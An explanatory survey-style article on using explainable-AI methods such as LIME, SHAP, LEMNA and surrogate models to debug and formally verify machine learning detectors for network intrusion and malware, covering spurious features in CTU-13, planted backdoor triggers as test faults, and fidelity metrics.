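# Using explanations to verify machine learning models in safety-critical systems and cybersecurity

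## Detectors, explainers and two meanings of verification

Organisations use machine learning models called detectors to find malware, phishing pages, network intrusions and vulnerable code. A detector labels files, network traffic, code or events as malicious or benign. Many detectors are black-box models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, and a person cannot follow their decisions by reading the model. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops explainers, which are methods for describing how a model decides. Analysts use the resulting explanations to judge alerts, and engineers use them to check the detector itself. Security researchers often call this checking "verification", but the word has a stricter meaning in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and hardware.

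### From network traffic to an alert

A network intrusion detector usually works on summaries of traffic. One program first groups packets into flows. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. (A port is a number that marks one end of a connection on a machine; web servers commonly listen on port 80.) A second program turns each flow into a row of numbers called features, such as its duration and packet count. CICFlowMeter, the usual tool in research, computes 80 features. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a design with 40, split among four random forests, each of which averages the outputs of many decision trees.

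*SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), works through an example on real flows from CTU-13, a public collection of about 64.9 million benign flows and 1.5 million malicious ones. The makers of CTU-13 produced the malicious flows by infecting virtual machines with real malware and recording the traffic. Nadeem and colleagues trained a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on all twelve features of these flows. It reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, the average of its accuracies on malicious and benign flows.

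The model labelled one benign test flow as malicious. The flow began on 17 August 2011, lasted 8.96 seconds, ran from source port 1703 to destination port 80, and carried eight packets totalling 492 bytes. In a working system, this label would have raised an alert in a security operations centre, where an analyst may face hundreds or thousands of alerts, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026). An explanation that helps analysts confirm or dismiss each alert faster is therefore valuable.

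Nadeem and colleagues distinguish three parties involved with a detector and its explainer. The model designer builds and trains the detector and is responsible for its correctness. The model user, typically an analyst, acts on its output after deployment. The adversary tries to get malicious traffic or files past the detector, and may study explanations to learn which features to alter, or tamper with the explainer to hide the change. The analyst mostly needs to know whether one alert deserves a response. The designer has the harder task of judging whether the detector will behave sensibly on traffic that nobody has collected yet.

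### Models a person can read, and explanations of those a person cannot

A detector needs no separate explainer if it is interpretable, meaning small and simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Nadeem and colleagues also trained a nine-node decision tree on the CTU-13 flows. Its balanced accuracy was 83.6%, not far below the ensemble's, and anyone can trace a new flow through it by hand. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a detector made of rules, each giving permitted ranges for some of the flow features. The detector raises an alarm when a flow satisfies none of the rules. Not every decision tree or rule set is interpretable, though. A tree with thousands of nodes is no easier to follow than a neural network, and replacing the feature names with integers can make even a short tree unreadable.

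For a black-box model, the designer applies an explainer after training to produce what is called a post-hoc explanation. The explanation may be local, accounting for the output on a single input, or global, describing the model's behaviour over all inputs. Explanations take several forms, and two matter most here. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. A surrogate is an interpretable model trained on, or extracted from, another model to reproduce its outputs.

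A surrogate can classify a new flow, so a designer can count how often its classifications differ from the detector's. An attribution for one flow is only a list of scores. Nadeem and colleagues found it difficult to predict from such lists how their ensemble would classify another flow, even one that resembled those already explained. The two forms overlap, since some attribution methods fit a small surrogate around one input and report its coefficients as the scores.

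### LIME, SHAP and LEMNA

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains a model's output for a single input. As described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), it creates many altered copies of the input, each missing a random selection of components, and records the black-box model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and keeping only a handful of components. Each coefficient estimates how much the output changes, near this input, when a component is present instead of absent. The procedure needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin warned that an explanation faithful near one input may not be faithful elsewhere, because a feature can matter locally but hardly at all globally, or the reverse.

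SHAP, "Shapley additive explanations", is based on Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start with a base value, the model's average output when no features are known. They then reveal the features one at a time and record how much the expected output changes at each step. These changes usually depend on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. The base value plus all the SHAP values equals the model's output for the input being explained. With many features the exact calculation takes too long, so software estimates the values by sampling or uses the structure of a particular type of model to simplify the calculation.

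Suppose a toy detector computes a suspicion score of 0.05 × duration in seconds + 0.002 × bytes sent. A flow of 9 seconds and 200 bytes scores 0.85. The average flow lasts 8 seconds and sends 50 bytes, so the average score is 0.50. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. LIME's result depends on the value used for an absent feature, which here is zero.

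| Feature | This flow | Average flow | SHAP value | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 9 s | 8 s | 0.05 × (9 − 8) = 0.05 | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 |
| Bytes sent | 200 | 50 | 0.002 × (200 − 50) = 0.30 | 0.002 × 200 = 0.40 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.35, the gap between this flow's score and the average. The LIME weights add up to the whole score, 0.85. SHAP ranks bytes first and LIME ranks duration first, but neither ranking is wrong, because SHAP compares the flow with an average flow and LIME compares it with an empty one. A reader who takes both columns simply as "importance" will think they conflict. The methods also differ on the real flow from port 1703, where SHAP gave its largest score, 0.23, to the connection state and LIME gave that feature a weight of only 0.01.

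In *LEMNA*, a paper from security research, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) objected to LIME's assumptions that the model's decision boundary is roughly straight near the input and that features act independently. Neither assumption holds well for a neural network that reads a program as a sequence of bytes, where the meaning of one byte depends on its neighbours. LEMNA makes altered copies of the input much as LIME does, by blanking out random features, but fits a mixture of linear models to the outputs so that it can approximate a curved boundary in pieces. A constraint called the fused lasso limits how much the coefficients of adjacent features can differ, so neighbouring bytes tend to enter the explanation as a group. LEMNA then selects the linear piece that best matches the boundary around the input and ranks the features by its coefficients.

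In one LEMNA example, a network had to find where a function begins in compiled code. It marked the byte 83 as the start with a probability of 0.99, and LEMNA ranked the run of bytes with value 90 just before it as the main reason. A LEMNA coefficient, much like a LIME coefficient, describes a local effect within a fitted approximation. LEMNA's approximation may fit more closely, but it is still fitted to a sample, which in these experiments was 500 altered copies of each input.

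### Verification as debugging and verification as proof

Nadeem and colleagues use "XAI-enabled model verification" for techniques that help designers debug a trained model and validate its correctness. A designer might compare the detector's decisions with expert knowledge, check whether it relies on features that should not matter, or inspect a surrogate model for defects. *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (2026), which concerns distributed energy resources such as solar installations, uses the word even more loosely. Its "consistency-driven verification" is an internal check that works alongside rules and SHAP scores to reduce redundant or low-confidence alerts.

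In formal methods, verifying a model means proving that it has or lacks a stated property. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) uses the term this way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general problem for neural networks. The verifier receives a network, a condition on inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and must decide whether any input that meets the condition leads to an unsafe output. The answer covers every input in the domain (the stated set over which the claim is supposed to hold), including inputs that appear in no dataset.

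Consider one property a designer might want: changing only the source port never changes the verdict. The sender's operating system typically picks this port arbitrarily, so it should carry no information about malice. Written out, the property is:

*For all flows x and x′ in the domain, if x and x′ agree on every feature except the source port, the detector gives both the same verdict.*

A designer debugging the model would compute SHAP values for some flows and see whether the source port scores highly. If it does, the designer might change the port on those flows and watch the output. There are 65,536 possible port numbers, so trying every one on 140 flows would take about 9.2 million runs of the model. This would show whether changing the port alone can change the output for those 140 flows, but not for any others.

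A verifier works from the structure of the model. Take a detector with two small trees that flags a flow as malicious when their outputs sum to zero or more. The first tree gives +1 if the source port is below 1,100 and −1 otherwise. The second gives +0.5 for a flow of five packets or more and −3 for a shorter one. The two trees have only four possible combinations of outputs. Short flows score −2 or −4 and are classified as benign whatever the port, so a designer who tested only short flows would find nothing wrong. Longer flows score +1.5 from a low port and −0.5 from a high one. The verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input, or in this case a pair of inputs, on which the property fails. Here the detector flags a flow of eight packets from port 1,050 but classifies the same eight packets as benign when they come from port 1,703.

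If the +0.5 is raised to +2, longer flows score 3 or 1, both malicious, and the property holds on every flow. The port still moves the score by 2, and SHAP will still assign it a contribution whenever the background data contain both low and high ports. The property can therefore hold despite a large attribution, and small attributions on a sample do not prove it.

Checking four combinations is easy, but in a real ensemble the number of combinations multiplies with every tree. Devos and colleagues note that such verification tasks are NP-complete, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Their algorithm narrows an upper and a lower bound as it runs, and can stop early with an answer that is incomplete but sound. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) study whether two inputs that differ only in chosen features can get clearly different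 outputs, which is nearly the same question as in the source-port property. They also estimate how many regions of the input space contain such an input, and test their tool on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

Security researchers have adopted the strict meaning too. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues apply it to neural networks that must withstand ordinary variation in traffic and attempts to disguise malicious traffic. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) define properties that must hold for all inputs and train detectors to satisfy them. One property, stability, limits how far the score can move when a single feature changes. A limit of zero guarantees the source-port property, but a looser limit still allows the classification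 of flows near the threshold to change. A weaker property, high confidence, requires only that a flow rated malicious with, say, 98% confidence is still classified as malicious after an attacker alters features that are easy to change.

They insist on all inputs for a reason specific to security. A guarantee that holds around most test samples is useful while new data resemble the test data, but malware changes over time and attackers look for unfamiliar inputs. However, a detector of Twitter spam accounts that satisfied five such properties caught 5.4% fewer spam accounts than an unconstrained model and raised 0.1% more false alarms.

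A verifier checks only the properties that someone has thought to write down. A detector that labels every flow benign, for example, satisfies the source-port property even though it detects no attacks. A designer reading explanations may notice a fault that nobody had anticipated, but this kind of debugging cannot show that no faults remain.

### The claim that verification needs equivalence

In a 2023 conference paper, Nadeem and colleagues made a recommendation that involves both meanings of verification. They wrote that safety-critical applications need an "equivalence relation" that ties any explainer used to validate a model to the model itself, and that this was not yet common practice in cybersecurity. Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023) judged in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* that explainable methods of any type were still far from widespread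 use in protecting real networks.

Post-hoc explanations are approximations. They can leave out details of the model or capture a different concept altogether, and attribution methods often disagree about the same output. A company could even extract a fair-looking surrogate from a model known to be unfair and use it to pass the model off as fair. A designer who finds no fault in an explanation may therefore have learned only about the explanation, not the model. Nadeem and colleagues advise using an interpretable model from the outset or, where that is impossible, a surrogate certifiably equivalent to the detector, meaning that both give identical outputs on every input in the domain.

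Equivalence in this sense must be proved, like the source-port property, so the recommendation applies a formal-methods requirement to work that the survey itself describes as debugging. The recommendation also suits some explainers better than others. A surrogate's outputs can be compared with the detector's, but a list of SHAP values for one flow has no outputs to compare, and it is unclear what it would mean for such a list to be equivalent to a model.

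## Finding faults in a detector by reading its explanations

Designers usually check a detector by generating explanations, looking for something that should not be there, and then changing the data or the model. They do this without proving that any explanation is equivalent to the detector. Nadeem and colleagues found three procedures for this in security research: conformance checking, influential feature analysis and surrogate analysis. Designers are usually looking for spurious features, which predict the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the task. A detector that relies on them can score well in testing and fail on a real network.

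### Three procedures

Conformance checking compares explanations with expert knowledge. The designer writes down what evidence an expert would use, generates explanations for a set of inputs, and investigates any differences. In an example from the survey by Nadeem and colleagues, Chua and colleagues trained a neural network to recover the types and signatures of functions from program binaries. Saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its effect on the output, showed which instructions mattered for each function. A plot of the network's internal representations showed whether instructions with similar meanings lay close together. A reverse engineer can judge both the maps and the plot. However, the procedure needs a reliable account of the right answer, which many security tasks lack.

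In influential feature analysis, the designer ranks the model's features by attribution over many inputs and checks whether each high-ranking feature could indicate an attack on the network where the detector will run. Chakraborty and colleagues used LEMNA in this way on a detector of vulnerable code, checking whether the highest-scoring pieces of code were related to the vulnerability. Feature rankings also help after deployment. When a malware detector's performance declines, the tool CADE reports which features have drifted furthest from the training data.

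When an explanation attributes a detector's output to a suspicious feature, the designer needs to run an intervention test, changing that feature in some inputs and observing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Without this test, the designer cannot tell whether the fault is in the detector or the explanation.

In surrogate analysis, the designer runs the detector on many inputs, fits a small tree or rule set to its outputs, and reads the rules. A rule such as "malicious if the flow began after 16 August" would stand out. Dolejš and Jureček extracted rules from malware detectors and checked whether the rules made the same mistakes as the detectors. The tool TRUSTEE extracts decision trees from network-security models. The surrogate may contain a bad rule that the detector doesn't follow, so the designer still has to run the detector on inputs that the rule covers.

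### A botnet detector that relied on the date

In a tutorial, Nadeem and colleagues apply influential feature analysis to their two CTU-13 detectors, the gradient boosting machine and the nine-node tree. The tutorial follows a designer who wants to detect botnet traffic on a company network and has some idea of how an infected machine behaves. Nadeem and colleagues generated explanations for 140 test flows: 50 detected attacks, 50 correctly classified benign flows, 20 false alarms and 20 missed attacks.

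SHAP showed that the boosting machine relied heavily on destination port, source port and start time. The tree also used source port and start time. Nadeem and colleagues trained the tree on the labelled flows rather than on the boosting machine's outputs, so it was not a surrogate. The two models therefore learned the same shortcuts independently, which suggests a fault in the data.

CTU-13 records start time as Unix time, the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970, so every flow that arrives after deployment will have a value outside the training range. In the tutorial's test of this feature, moving the start time of one flow back by four weeks changed the boosting machine's verdict from malicious, with a probability of 65%, to benign, with a probability of 94%. The flow was benign, so the new verdict was correct, but the date was the only thing that had changed.

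Source port became a sign of malware by a different accident, because the virtual machines behind CTU-13 used only a small set of ports. Standard feature selection would probably have kept both features because they predict the labels so well. Nadeem and colleagues note that several fairly popular studies had used them.

Retraining without start time and source port lowered the boosting machine's balanced accuracy from 86.4% to 74.4% and the tree's from 83.6% to 58.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Nadeem and colleagues consider this an improvement. The test flows come from the same recordings as the training flows and contain the same shortcuts, so the earlier scores were partly due to patterns that would not help either model on another network. The argument is sound, but the tutorial does not check it by testing the retrained models on traffic from elsewhere. The gap between the two models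 also grew from 2.8 to 16.3 percentage points, so the tree had come close to the boosting machine largely by using the spurious features.

### Misclassified flows and conflicting explanations

The tutorial then used explanations to look for the causes of individual errors. For the false alarm from port 1703, SHAP gave its largest scores to connection state code 54 and to the 186 bytes sent by the source. Nadeem and colleagues could explain the mistake only after looking at the training data, where both values appeared almost exclusively in malicious flows.

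For one missed attack, SHAP showed that destination port 3389 had pushed the verdict strongly towards benign. An analyst would expect the opposite, because this port serves remote desktop connections, a common target of attacks. In CTU-13, however, most machines that use remote desktop are benign. After the detector was retrained without start time and source port, both SHAP and LIME still ranked port 3389 first for this flow, so even the lower scores may partly reflect peculiarities of the dataset.

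Over the 140 flows, SHAP's and LIME's lists of the top three features disagreed at a rate of 25.5%. For the flow from port 1703, LIME's top three were source port, start time and destination port, while SHAP's were state, source bytes and start time. LIME's list included both spurious features, source port and start time. A designer who read only SHAP's list for that flow would have missed source port, which ranked fifth, although SHAP did reveal it across many flows.

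LIME also gave very low weights to all features for almost every flow. Nadeem and colleagues interpret this as a sign of low confidence in LIME's local approximation, but a reader might conclude that no feature mattered much and that similar flows would get the same verdict. LEMNA was even less useful. For the port 1703 flow, it gave the destination's type of service a coefficient of 1.0 and every other feature a coefficient below one billionth. Nadeem and colleagues had effectively disabled LEMNA's fused lasso because flow features have no natural order.

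### Backdoor triggers as known faults

The tutorial found faults, but nobody knows how many it missed. Researchers can measure this only if they know the fault in advance, so some plant one. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker puts into a model by tampering with its training data. They stamped a small pattern, the trigger, onto training images and gave those images a false label. The model then classified ordinary images much as before but usually assigned the false label to any image with the trigger. A correct explanation of that output should highlight the trigger.

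They built 36 such models from three image-recognition networks, varying the trigger's size, position, colour, shape and texture, and tested seven attribution methods on 100 images. For each explanation, they drew a rectangle around the highlighted region and measured its overlap with the trigger. They then replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those of the original image and checked whether the model then predicted the correct label.

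Results varied widely with the network and the trigger, and no method was best on every network. On the VGG-16 network with the trigger in a corner, replacing the region that LIME highlighted restored the correct label for 98% of images when the trigger was 20 pixels wide, 75% at 40 pixels and 60% at 60 pixels. The figures for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, were 63%, 13% and 24%. LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 models with several triggers, but on only 8 of the 18 with a single trigger.

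Lin and colleagues also found an image on which the explanation covered almost the entire trigger. Removing everything it highlighted still did not fix the fault, because the few remaining trigger pixels were enough to set off the backdoor.

This test was favourable in one respect because every image explained contained the trigger. A designer who does not know about a backdoor will mostly examine ordinary inputs, on which the model behaves normally.

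### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays labelled by bone age. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that a model had learned this shortcut, they added the same signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the affected class. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% of predictions switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

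They compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The middle column covers three gradient-based methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Maps compared | Three gradient-based methods | Guided backpropagation |
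|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that the methods find a visible tag when the designer already has tagged images to explain. The bottom row shows false alarms, where the maps highlighted the tag even though the model ignored it. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reliably showed that the model relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

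The second row represents a designer who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this designer to the fault. Their results clearly support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two models looked much alike. For the other three methods, the similarity was weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. The score does not measure whether a person would notice the difference or know what it meant.

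In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, looked at explanations of a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Among participants not warned about possible spurious signals, the median rating for faulty models was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for users of TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named in advance.

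Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed the measurements. They showed that the similarity score for known faults gave 0.965 to heat maps made of random noise, close to the 1.000 it gave to ideal ones. They instead tested whether a classifier could learn to tell faulty models from normal ones by their explanations. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on those of the other 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

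From attribution maps, the classifier was right 79.9% of the time for a planted square, 83.1% for a stripe and 71.7% for noise spread over the whole image. Even on images that lacked the artefact but belonged to the affected class, it was right 83.7%, 90.1% and 85.7% of the time, respectively. The explanations therefore contained information about the fault that people often could not see. However, the classifier learned each artefact's effect from 140 models whose condition was already known, while a designer normally has one detector and no such examples to learn from.

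*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a way to trace a wrong prediction back to regions of the training images. In its test, the researchers planted a patch in the training data that led a model to mistake ships with the patch for dogs. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the most salient pixels fell inside it. Here too, the researchers examined images that contained the patch.

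Security data can be easier or harder to interpret than these images. The flows in CTU-13 have twelve features with readable names, so a person who sees "start time" near the top of a list can recognise the problem without having suspected it. Detectors that read a program's raw bytes have no named features to list. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) chooses places in a Windows program file where spurious correlations might arise and uses integrated gradients to estimate how much a detector relies on each. This method checks only the places an expert already suspects, so it could miss a shortcut elsewhere in the file.

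### Rankings that change between training runs

Even when a designer has a readable list of features, the list may be different the next day. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks on two collections of network traffic. One contained 1,215,890 flows from a 5G network. The other, UDPLag, contained 674,463 flows, of which only 4,016 were benign.

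Benign flows are so rare that a detector that calls everything an attack scores above 99% accuracy. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing, was therefore preferred to accuracy. One neural network, trained on just three UDPLag features, had an accuracy of 99.8% but a coefficient of 0.867, and raised false alarms on 131 of 635 benign flows. With all features, decision trees and neural networks both had a coefficient of 0.999 on the 5G data, and decision trees did slightly better on UDPLag, with 0.997 against 0.985.

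On UDPLag, the most influential features changed with the explanation method and the random seed used in training. They also changed when the researchers altered the batch size, the split between training and test data, or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights). Yet these three alterations moved standard performance measures by no more than 0.1% and the Matthews coefficient by no more than 2%. For various models and explanation methods, the researchers also trained a new decision tree on only the top three features. Only one of the five trees on the 5G data and four of the eleven on UDPLag reached a Matthews coefficient of 0.95.

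Subasi and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that feature-based explanations have no tangible practical value for security experts. A new seed produces a new model, and two models with the same accuracy may really use different features, in which case both explanations could be right. A set of three features can also be influential in one model without being sufficient for another. The results do show that a designer must repeat the analysis after every retraining, and can learn little about the next model from an explanation of the current one.

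Agreement between models can also mislead. On the 5G data, Seq was the only feature that ranked near the top for all three types of model. If Seq is a counter assigned by the recording software, as its name suggests, it deserves the same suspicion as start time in CTU-13. Subasi and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

### Correlated features and impossible inputs

Overlap between features is one cause of unstable rankings. In UDPLag, 30 of the 77 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, and removing them changed the rankings. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves how overlap affects SHAP. SHAP needs the detector's expected output when some features are unknown, and there are two common ways to calculate it. Conditional SHAP averages over files with similar values for the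 known features. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features from other files, whether or not the combination makes sense.

Suppose that *m* features all encode the same fact about a file, such as whether its author compressed it to hide the contents, and that the detector uses only one of them. Under conditional SHAP, revealing any of these features reveals the fact. The expected output jumps from the average score to this file's score when the first feature appears, and then stays there. Each feature comes first in 1/*m* of the possible orders, so each receives the same value:

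*SHAP value = (score of this file − average score) / m*

If the file scores 0.9 and the average is 0.5, the feature the detector uses should receive an attribution of 0.4. If the table also contains three redundant features, all four receive 0.1. A spurious feature could therefore rank lower even though the detector relies on it as heavily as before.

Features that a detector does not use also receive credit if they are correlated with one it does use. With two features, one used and one unused, the unused feature's credit is half the difference between the average score of files that share its value and the average score of all files. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.5, the unused feature receives 0.15. In another collection of files, the first average might be 0.3, and the unused feature would receive −0.1 even though the detector is the same. Mohseni and colleagues confirmed this dilution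 of credit by adding redundant features to EMBER-2018, a standard malware dataset, while holding two strong detectors fixed. Credit moved away from the features the detectors used at close to the predicted rate, and detection performance did not change.

An intervention test reveals when an explanation credits a feature that the detector never reads, because changing that feature leaves the output the same. Interventional SHAP avoids this error for the same reason and gives such a feature a value of zero. This helps a designer who wants to know which features the detector uses. However, the method also runs the detector on impossible files, such as one with the byte statistics of one program and the imported functions of another. Training did not prepare the detector for such files, so its outputs on them may be unreliable, but they still affect the explanation.

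Network flows have the same problem. An explainer may query a detector with a flow whose average packet is larger than its largest packet, or with one that carries TCP flags but doesn't use TCP, a common transport protocol. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) calls this domain blindness. It proves that if an explainer queries only inputs that obey stated rules, two detectors that respond identically to those inputs will receive the same explanations. Without that restriction, two detectors could agree on every valid flow and still receive different explanations because they differ on an impossible one.

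They then modified LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods to respect such rules, and compared the standard and modified versions on four traffic datasets. For LIME, they made twelve comparisons, one for each combination of dataset and three types of detector. In six of these, standard LIME had a perfect repeatability score of 1.0, meaning it named the same top features every time it ran on the same input. In those six cases, the modified version scored between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. The perfect scores had depended on which artificial flows LIME queried. How much the rules contributed to the drop is unclear, because the modified version also sampled its artificial flows differently.

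Tests of the explanations were just as sensitive. One common test replaces highly ranked features with their average values and measures the correlation between the attribution scores and the change in output. This correlation should be positive for a faithful explanation, but it changed sign in five of the twelve comparisons, including all four with neural networks. For neural networks, LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. Integrated gradients dropped from second place to third.

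El-Mahmoud and colleagues also ran a test similar to planting a fault. They altered flows with a standard attack on neural networks, fixed any rule violations, and checked whether LIME ranked the altered features highly. LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6.4% of cases. The modified version of LIME did so in 15.2%, and improved the average rank of the altered features from 73.0 to 41.2. Even with the modified version, a designer who checked only the top feature would usually have been looking at an unaltered one.

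Agreement between explanations remained low after the modifications. Across all pairings of a detector with an explainer, the average rank correlation between lists of features was between 0.256 and 0.309, depending on the dataset. It averaged 0.366 among the modified versions and 0.217 among the standard ones. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between detectors, but explainers also disagree about the same detector. For one neural network on the NSL-KDD dataset, the LIME and SHAP rankings had a correlation of −0.137. Even with the modified methods, a flow can satisfy every stated rule and still be one that no real network would produce, and the changes to the gradient-based methods do not ensure that every query obeys the rules.

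## Fidelity: agreement on a sample of inputs

When two explanations of a detector conflict, a designer needs a way to tell which, if either, describes the detector. Researchers usually measure fidelity, the agreement between an explanation and the model on a sample of inputs. For surrogates, they mostly count the inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. To test attributions, they have to remove features or damage the model and observe the effects.

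### Counting matching outputs

The simplest measure is the share of inputs that the surrogate and the model label alike. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, write it as:

*fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ)]*

Here *f* is the model, *s* is the surrogate, *x₁* to *xₙ* are the sampled inputs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true labels, so a faithful surrogate copies the model's mistakes. Measuring it requires only outputs, so it can be used even for a closed language model.

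Fidelity is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day and a detector flags 1,000 of them. A surrogate that labels every flow benign agrees with the detector on 9,999,000 flows, so its fidelity is 99.99%. But it misses every flow the detector flagged, so the designer can't use it to learn what triggers an alert.

The F1 score for the malicious class exposes this surrogate:

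*F1 = 2B / (2B + S + D)*

*B* is the number of flows that both models flag, *S* the number that only the surrogate flags, and *D* the number that only the detector flags. The table compares three surrogates of the same detector.

| Surrogate | Matching labels | Detector's alerts reproduced | F1, malicious class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99.99% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags all 1,000 flows and 9,000 others | 99.91% | 100% | 0.18 |
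| Flags 900 of the 1,000 flows and 100 others | 99.998% | 90% | 0.90 |

The surrogate that flags nothing matches more of the detector's labels than the one that reproduces every alert and adds 9,000 others. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) also measures fidelity with two rates, the shares of the model's positive and negative outputs that the surrogate reproduces. These rates are 100% and 99.91% for the surrogate with the extra alerts, even though the detector never raised nine-tenths of that surrogate's alerts. The F1 score penalises the extra alerts.

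Averaging the classes' F1 scores can hide the problem again. For the surrogate that flags nothing, the unweighted mean of the two scores is 0.50, but the mean weighted by class size is above 0.999. The designer therefore needs the score for the malicious class alone. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each class when the data are imbalanced.

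Even a class-wise F1 of 0.90 does not show which alerts the surrogate misses. The 100 missing alerts might be scattered across many kinds of attack, or they might be every alert for one botnet. If a surrogate matches the detector on all of 1,000 randomly drawn alerts, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. That bound holds only while future alerts come from the same traffic. Covering the unfamiliar inputs that attackers look for would require a proof that the surrogate and the detector agree on them.

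Some detectors output an anomaly score instead of a label. For these, researchers often use R-squared:

*R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²*

Fidelity is sometimes measured by R-squared, 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *sᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)², where *yᵢ* are the model's scores, *ȳ* is their mean, and *sᵢ* are the surrogate's scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always answering with the mean, and a negative value means that it does worse. Munoz and colleagues instead define fidelity as 1 minus the average relative error. If a model outputs 9, 10 and 11 and a surrogate always answers 10, R-squared is 0 but their measure gives 0.93.

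Fidelity also depends on how complex a surrogate the designer will accept and how much of the input space it must cover. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted simple surrogates to a neural network inside circles of different sizes around one input. Smaller circles generally gave higher fidelity for the same complexity, but as the circle shrank, one feature's coefficient changed from positive to negative. A designer who sees only the fidelity score for the smallest circle may apply that surrogate to inputs outside it, where the feature has the opposite effect.

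### Removing the features that an attribution names

Researchers test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highly and running the model again. Two common scores are:

*comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named features)*

*sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the named features)*

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) applied both measures to KAIROS, a neural network that looks for attacks in records of how programs start one another, use files and open connections. These records form a graph in which each event is an edge. For explanations of one attack on one host, the paper reported a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. If the model rated an event at 0.95, these scores would mean that the rating fell to 0.13 when the edges named in the explanation were removed, and to 0.80 when only those edges were kept.

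They also removed single edges and checked whether the alert remained. Removing the edge that recorded a web server starting a command shell lowered the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert. Removing either of two other highly ranked edges lowered the score by 52% or 41% and also cancelled the alert. Removing either of two low-ranked edges changed the score by only 3% or 1%. Designers need this kind of intervention test, but this one covers only five edges in a single attack.

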